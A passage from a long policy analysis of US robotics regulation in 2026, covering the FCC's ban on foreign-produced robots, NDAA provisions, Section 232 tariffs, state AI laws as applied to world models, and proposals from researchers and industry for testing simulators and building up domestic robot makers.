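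The GUARD Act has gone furthest, because the House put part of it into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy law to which Congress often attaches technology measures. Kraus (2026) reports in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most federal AI legislation enacted since ChatGPT's release has gone through the NDAA.

Accounts differ on what the House passed. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), section 163 of the bill would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by "foreign adversaries", with exceptions for medical devices and for robots installed permanently in factories. John Moolenaar, the GUARD Act's sponsor, and his House Select Committee on China described something broader. Their *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House-Passed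 NDAA* (2026) says that the Pentagon would have to begin deciding whether to ban Chinese robots nationwide. The two accounts may describe different parts of a very long bill. Cleary Trade Watch notes that the Pentagon already faces limits on what it can buy from China, so a purchase ban alone would change little.

The bill then stalled for reasons unrelated to robots. The House passed it by only 216 votes to 212 because most Democrats objected to the war in Iran, Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. House Republicans also planned to attach a disputed bill on voter identification. A week earlier, the Senate had voted 50 to 46 to take up its own version, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026), but the motion needed 60 votes. NOTUS's *Senate Democrats Filibuster Defense Bill to Protest Iran War and Budget Hike* said the bill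 might slip until after the November elections.

Legis1 reported that the Senate had taken no further step towards a debate by 1 September. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still referred to the NDAA by the number of the stalled Senate bill, which suggests that Congress had not yet agreed on a final version. The robot provisions are therefore best treated as proposals, as is the combatant command for autonomous systems, which would give drones and other unmanned machines their own top-level military headquarters.

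### How the ban on foreign robots works

The FCC's decision of 28 July, which the news agency AFP described as a ban on foreign-made humanoid robots, also covers many other machines, but it applies only to models that the FCC had not already approved.

Nearly every device that gives off radio waves needs FCC approval before anyone can import or sell it in the United States. The FCC can't approve anything on its "Covered List" of equipment that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. On 27 July a group of agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC its findings on foreign robots, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026). Existing law then required the FCC to add the robots to the list, which it did the next day, so the administration didn't need Congress to pass a new law.

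Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* sets out which robots count. The machine must

- move on the ground;
- be able to work at a distance from its operator;
- weigh more than 4.4 pounds (about two kilograms), including any docking station;
- have a sensor, a network connection and software that controls its movement or collects data.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots?* (2026) adds that this description fits delivery robots, driverless forklifts and even robot vacuum cleaners. The ban exempts arms bolted to a factory floor, so it does not apply to most ordinary industrial robots. It also exempts cars, drones and medical robots, because other rules cover them.

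The ban applies to "foreign-produced" robots, whatever the nationality of the company that makes them. A robot counts as American only if it is made in the United States and American components account for more than 65 per cent of its total component costs. From 2029 the figure rises to 75 per cent.

Few humanoids could pass that test today. By McKinsey's estimate, actuators make up at least 40 per cent of the cost of a humanoid's parts. If a company in Texas imports them and buys everything else at home, its American share would be at most

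100% − 40% = 60%

so its robot would count as foreign. The company could solve this by assembling the actuators in Texas as well. The rule counts the components that go directly into the finished product, so an American-made actuator might qualify even with Chinese magnets inside. In that case the robot would be legal but would still depend on China for the part that is hardest to replace.

Lawyers disagree on whether the 65 per cent rule applies to most commercial robots. The rule comes from a purchasing law that waives this component test for off-the-shelf goods. Morrison Foerster interprets the waiver as covering robots, as does Tom's Hardware's *FCC robot ban covers any ground robot over 4.4 pounds*. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the ban, argues that the waiver covers only government purchases and wants the FCC to confirm this. If the waiver does cover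 commercial robots, an American company could freely sell robots full of Chinese parts as long as it assembled them in the United States.

Companies can also ask the Pentagon for an exemption until 1 January 2028. They must list their owners and every component, and commit money to a plan for moving production to the United States. Morrison Foerster thinks a company that relies heavily on Chinese suppliers is very unlikely to succeed. The process may be quick for others. Two makers of home internet routers, Netgear and Amazon's Eero, received exemptions within weeks of a similar ban in March.

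The FCC (2026) said in a fact sheet that people can keep the robots they own and shops can keep selling models it has already approved. These include Unitree's G1, a humanoid that many laboratories use. Approved robots can receive software updates until at least January 2029, according to Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*. The ban also does not apply to federal purchases. Until Congress passes one of the purchase bans, the FCC's rule would let an army base buy a new Chinese robot that a shopping centre could not, although other restrictions might stop the base.

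### The case for the ban

The administration fears that foreign governments could use networked robots to spy on Americans, or take control of the robots remotely. The fear has some basis. *Trump administration bans Chinese hardware with eye on AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that two researchers found an apparent backdoor in a Unitree product in 2025. In *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026), robotics adviser Robert Little said some Unitree models had also been sending data to China without their owners' knowledge.

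The Foundation for American Innovation argues that forcing companies to store their data in the United States would not be enough, because someone abroad might still switch off a robot or use it to attack people. That argument is sound for Chinese robots but much weaker for a warehouse robot from Japan or Germany, which the ban also covers. Concern about spying alone can't easily explain such a broad ban. The think tank suggests that the Pentagon was also pursuing industrial policy by creating a protected market in which an "American Unitree" could grow.

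Some American manufacturers welcome the ban. Evan Beard, chief executive of the New York robot maker Standard Bots, called it one of the strongest technology-security actions in modern US history and compared robotics to the solar panel industry, which subsidised foreign companies came to dominate. Standard Bots had already lobbied the White House and Congress for such a step, and had raised $200 million in June to expand its American factories.

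The best argument for the ban is its timing. Washington acted against Huawei and ZTE only after American carriers had installed their equipment. Few American workplaces use humanoids yet, so keeping Chinese ones out now costs much less than removing them later. The government acted early this time, at least on foreign equipment. The ban came three months after Politico published Wald's remarks.

### What it may cost American companies and laboratories

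Critics doubt that the ban will produce an American industry. In Demaitre's report, robotics consultant Georg Stieler pointed to the example of drones. After years of restrictions on the Chinese drone maker DJI, the United States still has no competitive mass-market producer of consumer drones, and the American company Skydio left the consumer market in 2023. "Excluding foreign products is not the same as building a competitive industrial base," Stieler said. In the near term, he expects start-ups and researchers to lose access to future low-cost Chinese robots before anyone else offers comparable ones.

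Rueben Scriven of the research firm Interact Analysis thinks the ban is more likely to hold back American humanoid robot companies than Chinese ones. Most Chinese makers had not yet entered the US market, and many were looking to other parts of Asia. American companies that had hoped to build robots cheaply in China can no longer count on selling them at home. They also lose some of the free publicity from cheap Chinese humanoids, which had been getting Americans used to such robots at shows and in shops.

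Morningstar analyst Kangyuxiao Li said in ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) that the ban takes an important future market away from Chinese companies and protects American developers from price competition. But Li also said that it won't slow China's development of humanoids much.

Laboratories may lose less than Stieler fears, at least for now. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a company or research institution can still import up to 4,000 units of each unapproved model for testing and development. That is far more than any university needs. But the FCC has proposed cutting the limit to 40. A single laboratory could manage with 40 robots, but a company recording training data on a large scale probably could not. The think tank supports the lower limit because it would push researchers towards an American alternative,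 although it acknowledges that Unitree's humanoids are the only ones now on sale with an open platform for developers.

In June, Nvidia and Unitree announced a robot built around Nvidia's computer and due on sale in late 2026. Unless the FCC approved it before 28 July or the Pentagon grants an exemption, American customers may be able to import it only for testing. Nvidia, an American company, would then be unable to sell the robot to its American customers.

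The ban will probably hold American researchers back more over time. Morrison Foerster warns that even a small change to an approved robot may need new approval, which the ban could block. A laboratory can buy today's G1, but if Unitree gives it better hands next year, the improved version may be illegal to sell in the United States. American scientists would then have to wait for a domestic model or work with older hardware, while researchers elsewhere would have the better hands. This matters because progress in the field depends partly on how well a robot can touch and grip.

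China could also retaliate. Its foreign ministry promised to take "all measures necessary" to defend Chinese businesses, according to Quartz's *FCC bans foreign humanoid robot imports* (2026). Stieler thinks China could use its control of magnets, and restricting their export would hurt the companies the ban is supposed to help.

The FCC may still narrow the rules. It banned foreign drones and drone parts in December 2025, then removed some of them from its list within two weeks.

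### Talks now, tariffs perhaps later

Section 232 of a 1962 trade law lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. In September 2025, the Commerce Department announced an investigation of robots and industrial machinery under this law. The department had up to 270 days to investigate, a period that should have ended in May 2026, according to White & Case's *Trump administration initiates Section 232 investigation on robotics and industrial machinery*.

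The Commerce Department's investigation finished late. President Trump issued the White House proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026) on 28 October. According to its opening words, the Commerce Secretary submitted the findings within the previous 90 days. The proclamation orders negotiations but does not yet set a tariff.

An earlier proclamation on critical minerals allowed 180 days for negotiations and left open the option of a tariff afterwards, as Thompson Hine SmarTrade explained. On the same schedule, talks about robots would end in late April 2027.

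A tariff could affect American factories more than the FCC's ban does, because the investigation covers parts as well as the fixed robot arms that the ban leaves out. PMMI, the trade association for makers of packaging machinery, has already argued in its *Cross-Border Trade Updates* that the robots its members import pose little security risk and should not face tariffs. PMMI has a commercial interest in avoiding tariffs, but a robot that puts biscuits in boxes does seem unlikely to threaten national security.

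A tariff on parts would also work against the aim of building humanoids at home. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that a humanoid's parts cost about $46,000 from Chinese suppliers and about $130,000 from others. A hypothetical 25 per cent tariff would add $11,500 to the Chinese parts. They would still be far cheaper, so a manufacturer would probably pay the tariff and raise its prices. The tariff would have to exceed 180 per cent to make the two costs equal.

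### Rules for the body, few for the model

All these measures depend on where a robot or its parts come from, or on who is buying it. In them, AI appears mostly as a feature of the robot. For example, the FCC's definition mentions software, and the Humanoid ROBOT Act covers only humanoids with built-in AI.

The FCC's test doesn't consider who trained a robot's world model. It would treat a robot built in Ohio from American parts as American even if it ran on a Chinese model that anyone can download, and a robot from Shenzhen as foreign even if Nvidia had trained its model. Yet the administration warns that someone could take control of a robot, and that danger could come from the software in either machine. The administration has noticed part of this problem, since ABC News reported in July that it was considering restrictions on Chinese open-source AI models.

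Those restrictions would still depend on a model's origin, so an accurate Chinese model could be illegal while an inaccurate American one went unchecked. A robot that misjudges a wet ramp is just as dangerous to a hospital patient whichever country its model comes from.

The Pentagon is a partial exception. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the 2026 NDAA required it to develop a standard way to assess the AI models it uses, and created a committee of senior officials to set policy on advanced AI. A world model that guides a drone could fall under that assessment. Drafts of the 2027 NDAA also cover autonomous weapons and AI purchases. These measures apply to what the military uses, not to robots in shops, homes and hospitals.

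The absence of the words "world model" does not prove neglect. The 2020 law on fake media named a specific technique that soon went out of fashion, and Stanford HAI's own brief recommends tying safeguards to a system's use. A good law on robot safety might therefore never mention world models, but the federal measures since late 2025 include no such law. Those measures support Wald's claim that Washington is unprepared for what these models will do, though they also make it hard to argue that Washington has overlooked robots.

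### Would California's or New York's AI law cover a world model?

Two state laws put duties on the developers of the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow in January 2027. SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties, such as publishing a plan for managing severe risks, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The New York law takes a similar approach and uses the same revenue threshold.

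V-JEPA 2, the Meta model that can plan a robot arm's movements, gives an idea of the gap. Its developers estimated that the slow way of training it would have kept one graphics processor busy for about 60 years. A fast processor performs at most around 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the total would be at most

60 × 31,500,000 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations

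or about a fiftieth of California's threshold. The method they actually used was more than eight times faster. Large video generators probably come closer, but their developers seldom publish the figures.

The revenue limit of $500 million a year leaves out start-ups such as World Labs and Yann LeCun's company, which almost certainly make far less than that, while Google, Nvidia and Meta make far more. AgiBot, the Chinese robot maker, had nearly $300 million in revenue in the first half of 2026, so it could pass the limit, but it would also need a large enough model to be covered.

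Even a huge world model might not fall under SB 53, because the law covers only models designed for a wide range of tasks. The developer of a simulator that produces only street scenes would have a good argument that the model is too specialised. Google presumably has duties under the law because of its Gemini language models, but those duties would extend to Genie 4 only if Genie also met the definition. California's law may therefore cover Gemini but not Genie, even when Gemini directs events in a Genie world.

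SB 53 also fits world models poorly because it addresses catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. A self-driving car that hit a lorry because it had learned the wrong grip for wet roads would fall far below those thresholds. A developer could comply fully with the law without checking whether its simulated rain affects driving the way real rain does.

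The definition of AI that Congress adopted in 2021 covers systems that influence "real or virtual environments", so world models count as AI under federal law, but this brings no new duties. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", but the order did not change the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained.

In December, Transformer described three proposals in Congress that would go further. Each would create a regulator for the most advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to other people. That could help a patient knocked over by a hospital robot, if the final law covers the model inside the robot. If Congress copies California's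 threshold, the law won't cover robot models as small as V-JEPA 2.

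## What do researchers and industry propose?

Washington's measures so far mostly concern where robots come from. Stanford HAI's researchers want shared robot data and proof that simulations are accurate, while American robot makers want tax breaks, guaranteed customers and a federal robotics office. Two think tanks add proposals on deployment and the sense of touch. Of these proposals, only Stanford's would test whether a world model is accurate.

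### Sharing robot data

Zhang and colleagues want the National AI Research Resource to build up shared recordings of robots and teleoperators at work, and simulated environments for public uses, to help start-ups and universities compete with companies that run large robot fleets. The National Science Foundation would coordinate the system, other agencies would add test sites from their own fields, and states would support real-world trials through their purchases.

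Under such a scheme, a university that bought a robot arm with federal money might have to add the arm's recordings to the pool. A team elsewhere could use them to train a robot to search collapsed buildings, a task with great public value but few paying customers. The pool would need a common format for recordings from different robots. It would also lack some of the best data, because the brief doesn't propose making companies contribute, and few would volunteer the recordings that keep them ahead of competitors.

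Cheung, writing for the Wilson Center, proposes sharing test sites instead. National laboratories, ports, hospitals and factories would host trials in which approved companies could gather data, with protection for their intellectual property. Companies would probably accept this more readily, but universities would gain little if the companies kept the data to themselves.

A robot must be able to feel a screw's thread to learn to thread it, however many recordings it trains on. VerWey's February primer for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology recommends policies to address the shortage of good touch sensors and real-world data. The need is greatest in aerospace and defence factories, which make many different products in small numbers and often have to retool. VerWey also wants better statistics on who makes, buys and uses robots, since policymakers now depend on a few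 industry and bank reports. Counts of humanoid shipments in 2026 differ widely, which supports that request.

### Testing the simulation

Zhang and colleagues propose stricter tests the closer a system comes to physical action. The strictest, for a robot's planner, would be repeated trials in varied real conditions.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would develop the shared test methods. Agencies that oversee particular industries would define the conditions that matter, such as ice for vehicles, and decide which accidents companies must report. Until the methods are ready, existing safety regulators would keep requiring field tests.

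The brief also calls for someone other than the developer to choose the test conditions and run the tests. Even an honest outside laboratory can give a misleading result if the developer decides what to test.

### A city buys a self-driving shuttle

Under the Stanford proposals, a city that wanted a driverless shuttle between its railway station and its hospital, for example, would first describe the route, including the speeds, the weather and the junctions. It would then require bidders to open their simulators to inspection or provide an alternative that an independent body had validated.

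An outside laboratory would choose the tests and run a sample of them twice, once in the simulator and once on a track. In one test, a dummy cyclist falls 15 metres in front of the shuttle on a wet road. The shuttle is travelling at 36 km/h, or 10 metres a second, and takes half a second to react. If the simulator sets the tyres' grip at 0.6 when the true value is 0.4, the stopping distances are

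simulator: 5 + 8.5 = 13.5 metres

track: 5 + 12.8 = 17.8 metres

The simulated shuttle stops in time, but the real one hits the dummy at about 17 km/h. The manufacturer would have to correct the simulator, and probably make the shuttle drive more slowly in rain. Once the simulated and real results agreed, the laboratory could use the simulator to test thousands of variations that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage.

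To build the simulator, the manufacturer would have filmed the route, including people arriving at the hospital. Zhang and colleagues would let the manufacturer keep all its raw recordings until the laboratory had validated the simulator. The manufacturer would then have to delete everything except what it needed for further checks, and the city would need some way to confirm the deletion. If the street later gained a cycle lane, the manufacturer might have to film it again.

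In service, the shuttle would keep a time-stamped record of what it perceived, inferred and did. After a collision, the record might show that the cameras picked up a pedestrian, the software classified the pedestrian as a plastic bag, and the brakes came on a second late, which would suggest that the software was at fault. If the record showed snow and the laboratory had tested only in rain, the city might share the blame for running the shuttle that day. The accident report would then help NIST and the regulators improve their tests.

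These records would also contain images of passers-by, so the rule on keeping evidence conflicts with the rule on deleting footage. The brief does not say how long a city should keep the records.

Cost is a bigger obstacle, because a small city can't pay for its own test laboratory. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the science for rigorous audits does not yet exist. They want governments to fund its development as research instead of expecting manufacturers to supply it on demand. But they give no budget or deadline, so a city buying a shuttle next year would have to rely mainly on track tests and a human safety driver. The procurement rules also wouldn't apply to a shopping centre or private hospital that bought the same shuttle with its own money.

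### The robot makers' national strategy

On 21 April 2026, the day before Politico published its feature, a House Science subcommittee held a hearing called "Robots Made in America". Two of the witnesses were Jeff Burnstein, president of the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), and Evan Beard, head of the robot maker Standard Bots. Neither man mentions world models in his written statement, but both discuss AI-driven robots there at length.

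Burnstein (2026) wants a White House robotics office to coordinate policy, alongside the national commission that Congress is considering. He told the subcommittee that the United States led the field after the first industrial robot was installed in New Jersey in 1961. Japan overtook it by the early 1980s with government help, while American fears about jobs discouraged similar support.

The case for an office is that no one in government now follows the whole subject. *America Needs a National Robotics Strategy* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, describes robotics policy as split among dozens of agencies. *Robotics Roadmaps from Around the World Spotlight of the Month*, from IEEE RAS, a professional society for robotics engineers, similarly finds plenty of federal money, but in separate programmes for basic science, energy, medicine, space and defence. The Pentagon alone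 requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, but its job does not include helping companies sell robots to civilian buyers such as furniture factories.

A3 wants tax credits for robot buyers to cover installation and training as well as the machine. A small factory might pay $100,000 for a robot and $60,000 to fit it into the production line and train staff. A hypothetical 20 per cent credit would save the factory $20,000 if it covered only the robot, or $32,000 if it covered the full cost. The larger credit would help most where installation is difficult, a problem that often stops small firms from buying.

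Beard (2026) goes further and asks for federal loans, a robotics centre in every state and guaranteed government purchases. Agencies would commit to buying American robots and parts from several suppliers at a minimum price for three to five years. A parts maker could use such a contract to get a bank loan and build a factory before private orders arrived. In his testimony, Beard cites a rumour that Chinese suppliers of motors and gears work on profit margins of about 4 per cent, which would be too low to attract American investors.

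| Issue | Burnstein and A3 | Beard |
|---|---|---|
| Help for factories | Tax credits, faster write-offs and training | The same, plus loans and grants funded by tariffs |
| Government purchases | Agencies use robots early and widely | Guaranteed orders for American robots and parts |
| Imports | Worried about tariffs on allies' robots | Tariffs on subsidised robots and parts, and a ban on Chinese robots in sensitive plants |
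| Safety | Industry writes new standards with government help | Mainly protection from spying and sabotage |

A newer coalition, Robots for America, has similar aims for 2026 to 2028. It wants faster permits, more trained workers and autonomous transport across the supply chain.

These measures would help American companies build and sell robots, which would produce data for training world models once in use. But a tax credit is worth the same whether a robot's world model is accurate or poor. Unless the government attached conditions, the strategy could put more robots into workplaces before the tests that the Stanford researchers want are available.

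### Paying for results

Cheung comes closest to attaching such conditions. He wants federal agencies to become early customers for robots that handle dangerous materials, inspect infrastructure or fight wildfires, whether or not the robots look human. The agencies would pay according to measured results, such as tasks finished, hours worked and safety. For example, an agency cleaning up a nuclear site might pay part of the price on delivery and the rest only after the robot had worked for 500 hours without a serious fault.

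The idea is modeled on China, where officials plan to identify more than 100 valuable uses for humanoids by the end of 2026 and state-owned companies provide places to try them. According to Cheung, Chinese government purchases of humanoids and related systems rose from about 4.7 million yuan in 2023 to 214 million in 2024. The 2024 total was only about $30 million, so a few American agencies could match it without a large new budget.

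A contract that pays for results would also limit the government's losses if forecasts about humanoid robots proved too optimistic. VerWey says an affordable humanoid that outperforms people within ten years would be "a welcome surprise". If the robots failed under such a contract, an agency would lose only its first payments, but if it had promised to buy thousands, it would still have to take them.

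### Would workers gain?

Burnstein and Beard argue that robots will fill jobs nobody wants. Burnstein cites 438,000 vacancies in American manufacturing, and both cite a forecast of 1.9 million unfilled jobs by 2033. The economist Helper (2026), who testified at the same hearing, thinks the shortage is as much about pay as about skills. In 2024 a quarter of American production workers earned less than $18 an hour, the starting wage at Walmart, though production work is often harder and more dangerous.

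Helper doesn't expect robots to cause mass unemployment, since cheaper goods tend to sell in larger quantities. She worries more about who gets the gains. During England's Industrial Revolution, output soared while wages stagnated for about half a century. Helper therefore favours machines that workers can program and adjust themselves, and says the evidence shows this is better for firms too.

In reply, Beard cites a University of Minnesota study of manufacturers between 2010 and 2022, in which those that adopted robots increased employment by 15 per cent more than those that didn't. But growing firms are also more likely to buy robots, so the robots may not have caused all of the difference.

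### Import barriers and cheap research robots

Burnstein and Beard disagree most sharply over imports. Beard, who makes robots that compete with foreign ones, wants tariffs to offset foreign subsidies. Burnstein fears that tariffs on robots and parts from Japan, South Korea and Germany would deter small manufacturers from automating at all.

Large business groups agree with Burnstein. Business Roundtable's *Comments on the Section 232 National Security Investigation of Imports of Robotics* supports more American production but asks the government to avoid tariffs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Section 232 Robotics and Industrial Machinery Comments* points out that only one or two companies in the world make some specialised machines, and that some have no American producer. A tariff on those machines can't shift buyers to American suppliers. Jay Timmons, head of the National Association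 of Manufacturers, the main manufacturers' lobby, warns in its *New 232 Tariffs Could Stall Manufacturing Investment in U.S* that more expensive equipment could delay new factories.

Beard would return the tariff money to manufacturers as grants for buying robots. That would offset some of the cost, though a firm would still have to pay the higher price first and then win a grant. He would also let Chinese companies make parts in the United States through joint ventures. His model is a battery plant in Michigan that Ford owns and that uses technology licensed from China's CATL. But he would keep all foreign-built robots out of defence plants and critical infrastructure, which conflicts with Cheung's plan for a supply chain shared with allies.

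The Federal Communications Commission has since given companies like Beard's much of the protection they wanted from new Chinese mobile robots. Semafor's *FCC ban on new Chinese robots also hits US firms* reports that Chinese humanoids in the United States had been used almost entirely for research and entertainment, so US laboratories are more likely than factories to be affected first.

Kabir (2026), in *GrayMatter Robotics CEO*, supports the ban but argues that protection alone won't win the race. Federal grants for American research robots would help laboratories only once such robots exist.

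### Open data and national security

The Stanford researchers also want public support for open world models, whose weights and training methods anyone can use. But they warn in the same brief that cheaper autonomous systems could help poorer states and groups gain a military advantage. A recording of a robot closing a valve could be used to train a rescue robot for a chemical plant or a machine meant to sabotage one.

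Beard, by contrast, wants export controls on critical American robotics technology. Such controls would do little if an equivalent model were free to download. A public pool of robot data would also be as useful to Chinese developers as to American ones unless someone checked who was using it.

Zhang and colleagues don't say who could use the pool. One compromise would be to publish recordings of ordinary tasks, such as folding towels, and restrict those from power stations or military depots to approved users. This would protect the most sensitive data without hindering research much, though a hostile government could still use the public recordings to teach robots general skills. Keeping everything closed would let the companies with the largest fleets dominate, which is the problem the pool is meant to solve.

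### Does industrial policy work?

Supporters of a national strategy point to China and Japan, which had one and now lead. Doubters can point to South Korea and Singapore, which use the most robots per worker. VerWey attributes this to economic need rather than government orders. However, A3 lists South Korea among the countries with a national strategy, so either explanation could account for its high robot use.

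The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, also questions the diagnosis. In a public comment, FDD (2025) attributes the American trade deficit in industrial robots mainly to heavy investment by Germany, Japan and South Korea rather than to a failure of American industrial policy. It adds that foreign manufacturers have invested in American plants and often automate them. But it treats Chinese subsidies as a real threat, so its argument supports action against China more than a general programme to replace imports.

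Beard answers free-market critics by arguing that other governments have already distorted the market. He told Congress that laissez-faire is "unilateral disarmament" when a competitor has state subsidies. Helper gives a more precise reason for government to act. A small supplier may not buy a robot until its customers promise enough orders, so a worthwhile investment may never happen. This standoff is much like the one that keeps robot parts expensive.

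Helper's argument also shows where support could fail. If a factory earns too little because its foreign rivals are subsidized, a cheap loan leaves it with a debt it can't repay. Guaranteed orders would suit the supplier waiting for customers, but unless the government stopped buying from companies that missed their targets, the orders would also protect those that never become competitive.

### New rules or existing regulators?

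No prominent author appears to have argued that existing regulators are enough for world models in particular. Burnstein comes closest. He wants industry to write new standards, with government bringing companies together and helping them agree. This could be quick, since industry engineers know how the machines fail.

But Burnstein concedes that many existing standards date from when robots stayed in one place, away from people, and do not work well for machines that walk through homes. Industry standards would also let developers choose the conditions of their own tests, unless outsiders had a say. Zhang and colleagues argue that one world model can serve several industries, so a car regulator and a medical regulator might each see only part of a shared fault.

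They do not want a full set of new rules yet, and write that a "rigid regulatory playbook" would be "premature and ill-conceived". Fixed categories are a particular risk, because a company could avoid a rule for simulators by selling its product as a renderer. But they also want governments to act before the technology's direction becomes hard to change. They propose that governments pay for data and tests now, use public purchases to spread good practice, and add stricter duties where a system could hurt someone.

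Developing tests before requiring them is reasonable, since a law can't require a test that nobody has invented. Until those tests exist, though, a manufacturer can refuse to show its simulator to anyone who isn't an important customer. A narrow duty to keep accident records would not have to wait for NIST, because it doesn't depend on knowing how to measure a world model's accuracy.

Another proposal comes from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank led by former Google head Eric Schmidt. Its *Memorandum for President Trump on a National Robotics Strategy* combines lighter regulation with a licensing system for "trusted systems". A licence could speed up sales of safe robots, but officials would need a good test to decide which robots to trust.

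### Is racing China a danger in itself?

Most of these proposals assume a contest with China. Beniamino Irdi, for example, argues in the German Marshall Fund's *The AI Race Enters the Physical World* that the country that best combines language models with physical AI will gain a lasting industrial and military advantage. If he is right, a government that waits for perfect tests may let its rival set the standards first.

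Direct criticism of this race is hard to find among writers on robotics policy, but the Stanford brief makes part of the case against it. The brief calls early American leadership an urgent security priority, then warns that speed without reliable systems creates its own weaknesses. An army that rushed a poorly tested robot into service could end up with one that an enemy can easily deceive. Haste on either side would also give the other a reason to hurry.

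Burnstein described the contest differently to different audiences. In April he told Congress that no country could win the AI race without leading in robotics. In August he spoke at the World Robot Conference in Beijing about opportunities for the US and China to work together, the journalist Zhang (2026) reported in *China leading in global robotics race, but opportunities for China-US cooperation exist*. The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in that message. The two statements are compatible, since companies often compete on products while agreeing on safety standards.

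Sharing accident reports and test methods would be the easiest way to start. For example, China and the United States could compare how they check a simulated wet road, and they would not need to exchange robot designs or training data. This could make both countries' robots safer for the people who work beside them, though it would not end the competition.
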